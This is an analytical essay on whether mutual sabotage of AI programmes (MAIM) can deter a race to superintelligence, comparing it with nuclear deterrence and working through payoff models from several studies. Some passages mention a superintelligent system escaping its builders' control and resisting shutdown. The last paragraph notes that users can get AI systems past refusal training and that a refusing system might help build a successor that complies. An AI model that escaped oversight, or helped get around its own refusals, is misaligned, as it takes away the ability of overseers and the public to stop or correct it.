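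Two countries can both have secure submarines, and Morgenstern thought each should want the other to have them, but only one of them can have a decisive strategic advantage over the other. If governments expect AI to bring roughly equal benefits to every country that has it, protecting one country's programme takes nothing essential from the others. If they expect the first country to reach superintelligence to dominate the rest, every protected programme is a threat, even if its owner only wants to be safe from sabotage.

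The effect on nuclear forces matters as much. If Fearon is right that nuclear powers could still retaliate after AGI, an unstoppable programme might make its owner much richer without making other nuclear powers helpless. They would resent it as they would any other economic defeat, but they could still refuse demands that threatened their existence. The comparison with missile defence becomes much stronger if AI can find submarines or stop the missiles they fire, because the programme could then produce an actual missile defence, among other things.

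Neither comparison covers loss of control, because a submarine does not redesign itself and an interceptor that fails only misses its target. If a superintelligent system escaped its builders' control, defences against outside attack might also stop outsiders from shutting it down when nobody else could. Even the builder's allies could therefore have reason to want the programme to be vulnerable to attack.

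The ABM Treaty would also be hard to copy. Missile defences needed large radars and launch sites, which satellites could photograph and treaty officials could count. Satellites can photograph data centres too, but they can't show improvements in the software inside them.

### The conditions that made nuclear deterrence work

In their April 2025 article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with MAD. They identified seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, and judged that four were missing from MAIM and three were uncertain.

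| Condition of nuclear deterrence | Does MAIM have it? | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| There is a clear line that the other side must not cross | No | AI improves gradually, with no single step like a nuclear launch |
| Each side can see an attack coming | No | A country could hide data centres, or rivals could misjudge what its AI can do |
| Each side knows who attacked | No | AI could imitate another country's hackers |
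| The ability to retaliate survives an attack | Uncertain | Nobody knows what attacks advanced AI will make possible |
| Retaliation succeeds | Uncertain | The builder might move its work or rebuild |
| Weapons do not act by themselves | Uncertain | Advanced AI might escape human control |
| Both sides understand the situation | No | Governments have not adopted MAIM as a policy |

Hendrycks and Khoja replied that several of these conditions are irrelevant because MAIM, unlike MAD, does not rest on retaliation. Under MAIM, a state stops an AI project that it considers an imminent threat, whether or not anyone has attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption. Cold War strategists would more likely have called it prevention, since the AI's builder may be years away from harming anyone and may not intend to.

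The reply is right about the fourth and fifth conditions as Wildeford and Delaney framed them. A saboteur doesn't need to survive a nuclear attack if nobody has launched one. But it still has to expect the sabotage to work and consider how the builder might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore risk American dominance rather than bomb a data centre and risk nuclear war. Mueller thinks there must be some level of sabotage too small or ambiguous to provoke a nuclear response, though nobody knows where it lies. The safest actions for a saboteur are probably also the least likely to stop a determined builder.

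Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the builder loses its work either way. That is true of a single act of sabotage. But they want early sabotage to signal that the builder has crossed a line, and the builder can't negotiate with a state it has not identified.

On the first condition, they propose treating an intelligence recursion as the line. A state would need to object only to a huge fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help, not to every new model. They add that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how much damage would provoke that response. This is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM has no lines, but a state still has to find out when its rival has crossed one.

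The objection that AI research is difficult to observe is harder to answer. Modern War Institute recounts that British and American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, and some American officials still refused to believe it. A new AI model releases no such particles, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because a better algorithm may matter more. American officials professed surprise in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained cheaply.

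Suppose that one in ten of a rival's large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence analysts flag 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag nine of the ten real bids and nine of the 90 harmless projects. A government that attacked every flagged project would be wrong half the time and would still miss one real bid.

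Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to agree on inspections and other ways of checking, and they expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to act. Their point about the race is correct, but it supports MAIM only if mutual sabotage is less dangerous than the alternatives. A state with bad information may do less harm if it has no plan to act on that information.

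Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. If the only penalty for racing is losing the programme, a state that stops voluntarily loses almost as much as one that races and is sabotaged. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 100 to the builder, sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, and the builder loses 10 by trying, whatever the outcome. The attempt is worth 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10, which is better than giving up. If successful sabotage also caused the builder a further loss of 20, for example by damaging its power grid, the attempt would be worth 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −6, and the builder could be deterred.

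Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even when they don't stop the race, because they can push the builder towards safer methods. In the example, suppose a slower programme that kept people in charge of the research was worth 15 to the builder and would not provoke sabotage. The builder would then choose it over the bid for dominance. This makes their case more plausible, but the argument works only if rivals recognise the slower programme and leave it alone.

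### A race in which waiting brings no safety

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about the nuclear comparison. Two states are racing to deploy AGI. The prize is worth V, deploying costs c, and the system has a chance p of being safe. If it is not safe, both states suffer a disaster of size D. The state that comes second gets a share k of the prize. With these letters, which differ slightly from Tan's, the payoffs are:

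deploying first = (1 − k)pV − (1 − p)D − c

letting the rival deploy first = kpV − (1 − p)D

The expected disaster, (1 − p)D, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger. Tan assumes that k is about zero because the winner would dominate the loser completely. Deploying first is then better whenever V is greater than c/p. If c is 10 and p is 0.5, deploying first is better for any prize V above 20, whether D is 200 or 1,000.

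If D is 200 and the prize is worth 100, deploying first has an expected payoff of 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, compared with −100 for letting the rival deploy first. Each state therefore rushes to deploy, even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither had deployed. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens, here from 20 to 220, the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

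In Tan's model of a nuclear standoff, a government that waits gets a payoff of zero, because its rival is waiting too. If p is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, attacking pays only when the prize, V, is greater than (c + (1 − p)D)/p. With the same figures, V would have to exceed 220. If the enemy had a credible second strike and p fell to 0.1, V would have to exceed 1,900. A more destructive war would raise both thresholds. Tan finds no counterpart to this in the AI race, because waiting does not protect a state from a rival's unsafe system. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a less technical version of the argument, in which Washington and Beijing are both aware of the danger but more afraid of coming second.

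Part of the contrast comes from Tan's assumption that the nuclear rival stays at peace if the government waits, while the AI rival is certain to deploy. A leader who was equally certain of a nuclear attack, like Davis's fatalistic leaders, would also have little reason to wait. If the AI rival had only an 80 per cent chance of deploying, waiting would have a one in five chance of avoiding the disaster. To justify deploying first, the prize would then have to be worth more than 60 when D is 200, and more than 220 when D is 1,000, so the size of the disaster would matter again.

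MAIM is meant to change this assumption, since sabotage makes the rival less likely to deploy. Tan also accepts that reliable monitoring could let both states slow down while neither was close to AGI, though he expects a sprint near the end. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose whether to race at all. In that model, restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of going first.

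### What the second mover might keep

Tan's assumption that the loser gets almost nothing may also be wrong. Wildeford and Delaney argued that China was only about six months behind the United States in early 2025 and could probably steal American models. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then use it more effectively. RAND researchers think a country could lose the race to advanced AI but pull ahead later by coping better with the disruption it causes. Electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies, which gave latecomers time to adopt them. These arguments are weaker if an intelligence recursion fits five years of progress into six months, or if the follower has too few chips to run the models it steals.

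With p at 0.5, c at 10 and D at 200, Tan's formulas give these results for different shares:

| Second mover's share of the prize | Deploying first beats coming second if the prize exceeds | Deploying first has a positive payoff if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 220 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 293 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 367 |
| 0.5 | never | 440 |

Tan points out that the suicide region vanishes if the two states share the prize equally. On the table's figures, giving the loser a quarter of the prize only doubles the lower limit, and the region disappears only when the loser's share reaches about 48 per cent. Promising the loser a modest share would not stop the race in this model.

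Fearon's argument is a stronger objection because it changes what the states are racing for. Tan's prize includes power over the loser. If the loser keeps a nuclear force that the winner can't destroy, the prize might be a large economic lead instead of control of the world. That could reduce V as well as raise k, although the economic gains alone might still keep both states racing.

If AGI had not made its existing submarines and missiles vulnerable, the loser of the AI race could still use them for a second strike. That threat could deter the winner from invading or making extreme demands. It could not give the loser a share of the winner's growth or protect either country from a system that the winner had lost control of.

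## Would showing that an AI programme cannot be stopped calm rivals or remove restraint?

If a government protects its AI programme well and lets its rivals see this, they may give up any plan to attack it. But the government may then feel free to do things it had avoided for fear of provoking them.

Suppose a rival expects to lose 100 if the builder of an AI programme finishes it and becomes dominant. Striking the programme reduces the rival's payoff by 30, whether or not the strike works. The builder gains 60 by finishing and loses 20 if a strike stops it. It could instead gain 30 by running a more limited programme that the rival would accept. The rival sees what the builder is doing before deciding whether to strike.

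If a strike has a 0.6 chance of success, it would save the rival 60 on average, while the rival would lose 30 by striking, so a builder that races can expect a strike. Racing is then worth 0.4 × 60 − 0.6 × 20 = 12 to the builder, which is less than it gets by holding back. If better protection cuts the chance to 0.35, racing is worth 0.65 × 60 − 0.35 × 20 = 32, so the builder races. The rival then strikes, because a strike saves it 35 on average, more than the 30 it loses. If the chance is 0.1, a strike would save the rival only 10, so it does not strike and the builder finishes.

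| Chance that a strike succeeds | Builder | Rival | Builder's expected gain | Rival's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Holds back | Does not strike | 30 | 0 |
| 0.35 | Races | Strikes | 32 | 95 |
| 0.1 | Races | Does not strike | 60 | 100 |

Nobody attacks at 0.6 or at 0.1, but the rival loses nothing at 0.6 and loses 100 at 0.1. Strong protection can therefore preserve peace while removing restraint.

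The rival strikes a racing builder when the strike's chance of success is above 30/100 = 0.3. The builder races despite expecting a strike when that chance is below (60 − 30)/(60 + 20) = 0.375. Strikes therefore happen only when the chance is between 0.3 and 0.375. Different payoffs can widen that range or eliminate it.

| Change to the example | Builder holds back if the chance is | Rival strikes if it is | Builder finishes in peace if it is |
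|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.375 | 0.3 to 0.375 | below 0.3 |
| Finishing is worth 100 to the builder | above 0.58 | 0.3 to 0.58 | below 0.3 |
| Holding back is worth 40 | above 0.3 | never | below 0.3 |
| A successful strike costs the builder 60 | above 0.3 | never | below 0.3 |
| Striking costs the rival 70 | above 0.7 | never | below 0.7 |
| The finished programme costs the rival only 25 | never | never | anything |

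A builder could hold back while it improved its protection, then race once the chance fell below 0.3. A rival that foresaw this would know its time to act was running out and might strike early.

### Resilience in place of threats

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr (2026) proposes that the United States and China combine resilience with restraint. Resilience, the centre of the proposal, includes hiding, dispersing and duplicating parts of the AI industry so that a surprise attack could not cripple it. Restraint mainly means formal promises not to attack each other's AI programmes, along with openness about policy and cooperation against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also gather more intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind.

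Mazarr wants resilience to be the AI counterpart of guaranteed nuclear retaliation. He argues that MAIM, in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, the superpowers stayed at peace because neither could carry out a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would keep rivals permanently ready to attack. He accepts that each superpower sometimes tried to escape its vulnerability, but Milne's archival research suggests that they never really stopped trying.

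Beyond protecting data centres, his plan calls for better protection of power supplies and other infrastructure, stronger cybersecurity, and practice in operating with damaged systems. In the example, protecting the builder's data centres lowers the chance that a strike succeeds, while using these other measures to protect the rival's society and armed forces lowers what the rival loses if the builder finishes. If that loss fell from 100 to 40, the rival would need more than a 75 per cent chance of success to justify a strike. Suppose the builder's gain from finishing also fell from 60 to 25, because it could no longer force much out of a well-prepared rival. The builder would then prefer the 30 it gets from holding back, even if nobody could stop it.

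A missile submarine preserves its owner's ability to refuse a stronger state's demands, so it resembles the rival's protected society more than the AI builder's protected data centre. If Mazarr's proposal can bring restraint as well as peace, it is mostly because it helps the countries that might face someone else's superintelligence.

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy likewise combines a more resilient AI industry with new ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. They intend it to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course the technology takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible. They do not intend it to win the race or to slow anyone down. It is a plan for peace more than for restraint, because a country could follow it and still race as fast as it liked.

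Protection also has an advantage over threats of retaliation. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack on an AI programme into making the attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and making peace more rewarding. A threat to retaliate is weak against sabotage, assassination or a cyberattack that the victim can't trace. Spare data centres help whoever the attacker is, and they reduce the pressure to retaliate on a guess.

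Mazarr's confidence depends heavily on how he expects AI to develop. He thinks superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, and that many of its advantages will take years to turn into tested discoveries and manufactured goods. If so, there would be no single moment when anyone could gain total dominance. He also reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He concedes that this could change if one side came to expect a sudden strategic defeat.

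*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) takes a sudden leap more seriously. It says the early stages of AI speeding up its own development are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents have become crucial to building new systems. Mazarr's case for calm depends more on slow progress than on resilience, since a rival has little reason to attack even a vulnerable programme if progress is gradual. If he is wrong about gradual progress, making a programme unstoppable removes one of the few obstacles to its builder becoming dominant.

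### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identified the variables that affect the likelihood of preventive war and applied them to three AGI scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

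Mazarr gives practical reasons to expect few attempts at prevention. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and both would face the poor intelligence and unclear thresholds that Wildeford and Delaney described. In the example, these obstacles make a strike unlikely to succeed and likely to bring the attacker serious harm, so the builder may already be able to finish without being attacked. Extra protection would then do little to reduce the chance of an attack, which was already low.

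A state that already has a monopoly on AGI faces fewer of these obstacles. It knows that AGI is possible and what it can do, and AGI may have given it better weapons and intelligence. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act on a forecast, with weaker technology. This would explain the difference that Burdette and Demelash found, and it means the most dangerous period could come after a programme has succeeded.

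### Protection as a sign of hostile intent

Hendrycks and Khoja expect heavy protection to alarm rivals. Under MAIM, states would avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja worry most about a builder that hardens its project while refusing demands for transparency and negotiation, even after rivals have begun to interfere with its work. They argue that rivals would then have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". They also see a benefit in making the builder spend money on protection, since that money would not go into research.

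When a builder protects its AI programme from being stopped, how much a rival learns about the builder's aims depends on how likely a peaceful builder would be to do the same. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the builder wants dominance, and that 90 per cent of builders who want dominance would protect their programmes. If 60 per cent of peaceful builders would too, seeing a protected programme raises the rival's estimate only from 30 to 39 per cent. If 10 per cent of peaceful builders would, the estimate rises to 79 per cent.

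Peaceful builders have good reasons to improve their security, because criminals, terrorists and spies may want to steal their models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale, on which level five would stop the best-resourced operations by a foreign state. People generally put AI companies at level two or three. A company that reached level five would keep out both thieves and saboteurs, and outsiders could not tell which had worried it more. Burying a data centre under a mountain is harder to explain as a precaution against theft. Refusing all inspection as well would be even stronger evidence, which supports the narrower form of Hendrycks and Khoja's argument.

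A builder could try to avoid suspicion by letting rivals inspect a programme that they could not stop. Inspectors might find that the builder was holding back, which would reassure everyone. But if they found that the builder was racing, the rivals would know that they were losing and still have no good way to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost all hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. This would be a desperate choice. If war did Russia 80 units of harm and had an even chance of preventing a loss of 100, it would prevent an expected loss of 50 and leave Russia 30 worse off on average. War would make sense only to leaders who thought it much less harmful or more likely to succeed, or who expected it to come anyway.

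### When sabotage stops working

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a different danger in good security. If AI helps companies find and fix weaknesses in their own computers and watch for intruders, covert sabotage may become impossible. States that still wanted to stop a project could then do so only with missiles.

Suppose a rival that tries covert sabotage loses 10 and has a 0.5 chance of stopping a programme. If it attacks with missiles, it loses 60, including the risk of nuclear war, and has a 0.7 chance. It would again lose 100 if the programme were finished.

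| Builder's protection | Value of sabotage to the rival | Value of a missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 − 10 = 40 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Strong against sabotage only | 5 − 10 = −5 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Strong against sabotage, with dispersed data centres | 5 − 10 = −5 | 50 − 60 = −10 |

A builder that improved only its computer security would make missiles its rival's best option. It could avoid this by protecting its buildings first, or by protecting its buildings and computers at the same time.

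If the builder took the missile threat seriously, it would still hold back, because racing would be worth only 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 20 = 4. The greater danger is an attack on the wrong target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has started to hide its work. Sabotaging the wrong building would embarrass the government and might reduce its payoff by 10, but firing missiles at it could start a nuclear war.

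They point out that trouble could begin even if only some rivals lost the ability to sabotage a programme. They also doubt that cyberattacks can stop a well-defended project, since states with strong cyber forces have rarely achieved much with them, even in wars. If they are right, MAIM may rely on missiles from the beginning.

A programme could also become unstoppable without anyone trying to protect it. Better algorithms and chips reduce the computing needed for a given result, and developers are learning to train models on computers in many places at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence by sabotage to slow AI development for a while at most. In the main example, the chance of a successful strike might fall gradually from 0.6 to 0.1 over several years, and the builder would stop holding back at some point during that decline.

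### What else could a rival do?

A government that decides against a strike might speed up its own AI programme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this choice with rough scores. People who favour racing assume that each state gets 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only the other races, so racing is better whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for racing together to 1, because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the score for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not become dominant.

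They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with their scores, racing earns the same as holding back if the other side holds back, and 1 point more if the other side races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

Their better argument is that each government's choice affects the other's. Suppose a rival would race with probability 0.8 if the first government raced, but only 0.3 if it held back. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, and holding back is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. An unstoppable programme could weaken this effect. A rival that can still sabotage a programme can wait to see whether its builder starts to race, but without that option it may start racing early as insurance.

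*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the choice as a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides sabotage each other. Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse.

Repeated play does not help, even though a player that expects to meet its opponent again usually has more reason to cooperate. With the racers' scores of 3, 4, 2 and 0, a government that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round if the other side stops cooperating. Cooperation can last if the government values each round at least half as much as the one before. But if racing alone once brings permanent dominance, the cheat gets 4 in every round and its victim never has a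 chance to punish it. This is one plausible way for repetition to fail in an AI race.

A rival could also threaten the builder's satellites, trade or allies instead of the AI programme. If it credibly promised to do 40 worth of damage to them once the programme was finished, finishing would be worth only 60 − 40 = 20, and the builder would hold back even though its data centres were safe. Nuclear deterrence worked in much this way, since each superpower threatened the other's cities but could not stop it from building weapons. Such a threat is weak because, once the builder has finished, carrying it out may bring the rival only more punishment from a much stronger opponent. The rival would do better to impose smaller penalties while the programme was still under way.

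A rival might change how it operates its nuclear forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI makes submarines and missiles easier to find, governments may have to treat more ambiguous signs as a possible attack. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Several governments have promised that people will remain in control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect this limit. They cite the Soviet Perimeter system as a precedent, although specialists disagree about how automatic it was.

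Such a change could leave everyone in more danger even if nobody attacked a data centre. If it raised the chance of accidental nuclear war from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, the chance over 20 years would rise from about 2 to about 10 per cent. The builder of the AI programme would share that risk, so it has reason to care about its rival's confidence in the rival's own nuclear forces, as well as its own safety from sabotage.

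### One protected programme or two

If both countries protect their AI programmes, neither can easily attack to preserve a monopoly. Suppose one country, the leader, reaches AGI first. A monopoly is worth 60 to it and sharing AGI with the follower is worth 30, so preventing the follower from reaching AGI would gain it 30. Attacking the follower's programme would reduce the leader's payoff by 10, whether or not the attack succeeded. If the attack has a 0.5 chance of success, it is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5, so the leader attacks. If protection lowers that chance to 0.2, the attack is worth 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4, so the leader does not attack.

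Protecting the follower's programme does more for stability than protecting the leader's. It makes it harder for the leader to turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one, whereas protecting the leader's programme makes it harder for anyone to interfere with the leader's advance. A follower that expects to catch up also has less to lose when the leader finishes, and so less reason to strike. Cold War strategists had less need to make this distinction, because a country with 300 secure missiles could deter one with 1,000.

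However, two programmes that cannot be stopped also create two chances of an accident. If each has a 10 per cent chance of producing a system that escapes human control, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 19 per cent. Neither government could stop the other's programme, even if it saw the other about to make such a mistake.

### How far ahead, and how safe?

How much a rival loses when the builder finishes depends on the size of the builder's lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether one step in AI capability would be enough for dominance. A country whose AI was at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. In the example, a rival that was slightly behind and expected to lose only 20 would not accept a loss of 30 to strike, even if success were certain.

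Rivals may also stay close by stealing models or training their own on the leader's outputs. Security against spies would stop this, so it could widen the lead while protecting the programme. Spare data centres and backup power protect the programme without making its models harder to copy. A builder wanting to discourage attacks without frightening its rivals might therefore put more effort into surviving damage than into secrecy, though it would have to accept more theft.

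As Fearon argued, nuclear weapons can also limit the loss. Partly for this reason, CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States.

The danger of losing control of AI changes the builder's choice as well as the rival's. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the finished system escapes human control, in which case everyone loses 100. Finishing is now worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 100 = 28 to the builder, slightly less than the 30 it gets from holding back, so it would hold back even if nobody could stop it. But if the builder thought the risk was only 5 per cent, finishing would be worth 52, and it would go ahead however worried its rivals were.

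Root's last model also includes growing dangers from misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of AI, and in that model these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's result was bleaker because the model assumed that the rival was certain to deploy its own system. Shared danger is most likely to restrain an unstoppable programme when its builder believes in the danger and expects the other side to hold back too.

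A race makes this harder. Rendall and colleagues name three risks: a rival pulls ahead, the race leads to war, or people lose control of AI altogether. A government that fears falling behind may cut corners on safety and so increase the risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues see little sign so far that China is determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, without provoking China into racing.

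### Can a builder promise not to use its advantage?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways the United States could finish a powerful AI system and still reassure its rivals. They use "restraint" to mean not using AI to threaten another country's survival, even if doing so would be easy. They reject Hendrycks and Khoja's view that states can never trust a rival with superintelligence, but they find such trust hard to earn.

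Uncertainty makes it easier. A rival might think there was an even chance that AI could give anyone dominance, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then obtain it, and an even chance that it would use it to destroy other countries' independence. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15 per cent. If losing independence counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss is 15, which is less than the loss of 30 from a strike. If further progress raised the first two estimates to 95 per cent each, the expected loss would be about 45, and the rival would strike if it thought a strike had more than a two-in-three chance of success. Promises about how AI would be used therefore matter more as AI improves.

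Spending money to show good intentions does not help much. Suppose a builder would lose 30 in a preventive war. A builder with no wish to dominate others would spend up to 30 to convince its rival of this and avoid the war. An aggressive builder that expected to gain 60 from dominance would spend up to 90, because avoiding the war would also let it collect the 60. Patell and Guest show that the aggressive builder can always afford to copy the peaceful one, so the rival learns nothing from the spending.

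A promise is more credible if a government would lose something by breaking it. Public commitments put its reputation at risk, and a stronger role for Congress in decisions about war would make those commitments harder to break. But the penalty has to outweigh the gain from dominance, here 60, and a dominant state may not care much about its reputation abroad. Also, even if the present government is sincere, the next may not be.

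Patell and Guest derive a limit on how much of this doubt a rival will tolerate. If preventive war would certainly work, the rival holds back only while the chance that the builder turns aggressive is no higher than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination. On the present figures, this limit is 30/100, or 30 per cent. If an attack may fail, the limit is 30 per cent divided by the attack's chance of success.

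| Chance that a strike succeeds | The rival holds back if it thinks the chance of domination is |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% or less |
| 0.6 | 50% or less |
| 0.35 | 86% or less |
| 0.1 | anything up to 100% |

Protection and promises can therefore partly replace each other in keeping the peace. If a strike has a 0.35 chance of success, a rival sure of being dominated would attack, but a promise that left it only 80 per cent sure would be enough to deter it. If the chance is 0.1, the rival does not attack whatever it believes. The promise then no longer affects whether there is a war, but it matters more to the rival because the rival has no other protection.

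Patell and Guest consider stronger guarantees, though they admit that no government is likely to accept them soon. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, agreeing that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The threat would deter the United States only if it valued the chips more than dominance, and an aggressive United States might take them back by force. The arrangement would also weaken the programme's protection, because the host could switch off part of it.

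Another idea is to build weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked, or that disable themselves outside a permitted area. These limits apply to the weapons, so the builder could keep its data centres as well protected as before. Rivals would have to check that these weapons made up most of the arsenal, that nobody could activate them by faking an attack, and that the United States was not secretly building others. They would also have to trust that its AI would not design a new kind of weapon that the agreement did not cover. It could be easier to restrict software than weapons, for instance by training AI systems to refuse any request that threatens another country's sovereignty. But users can get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent, and a system that reliably refused such requests might help to build a successor that would carry them out.
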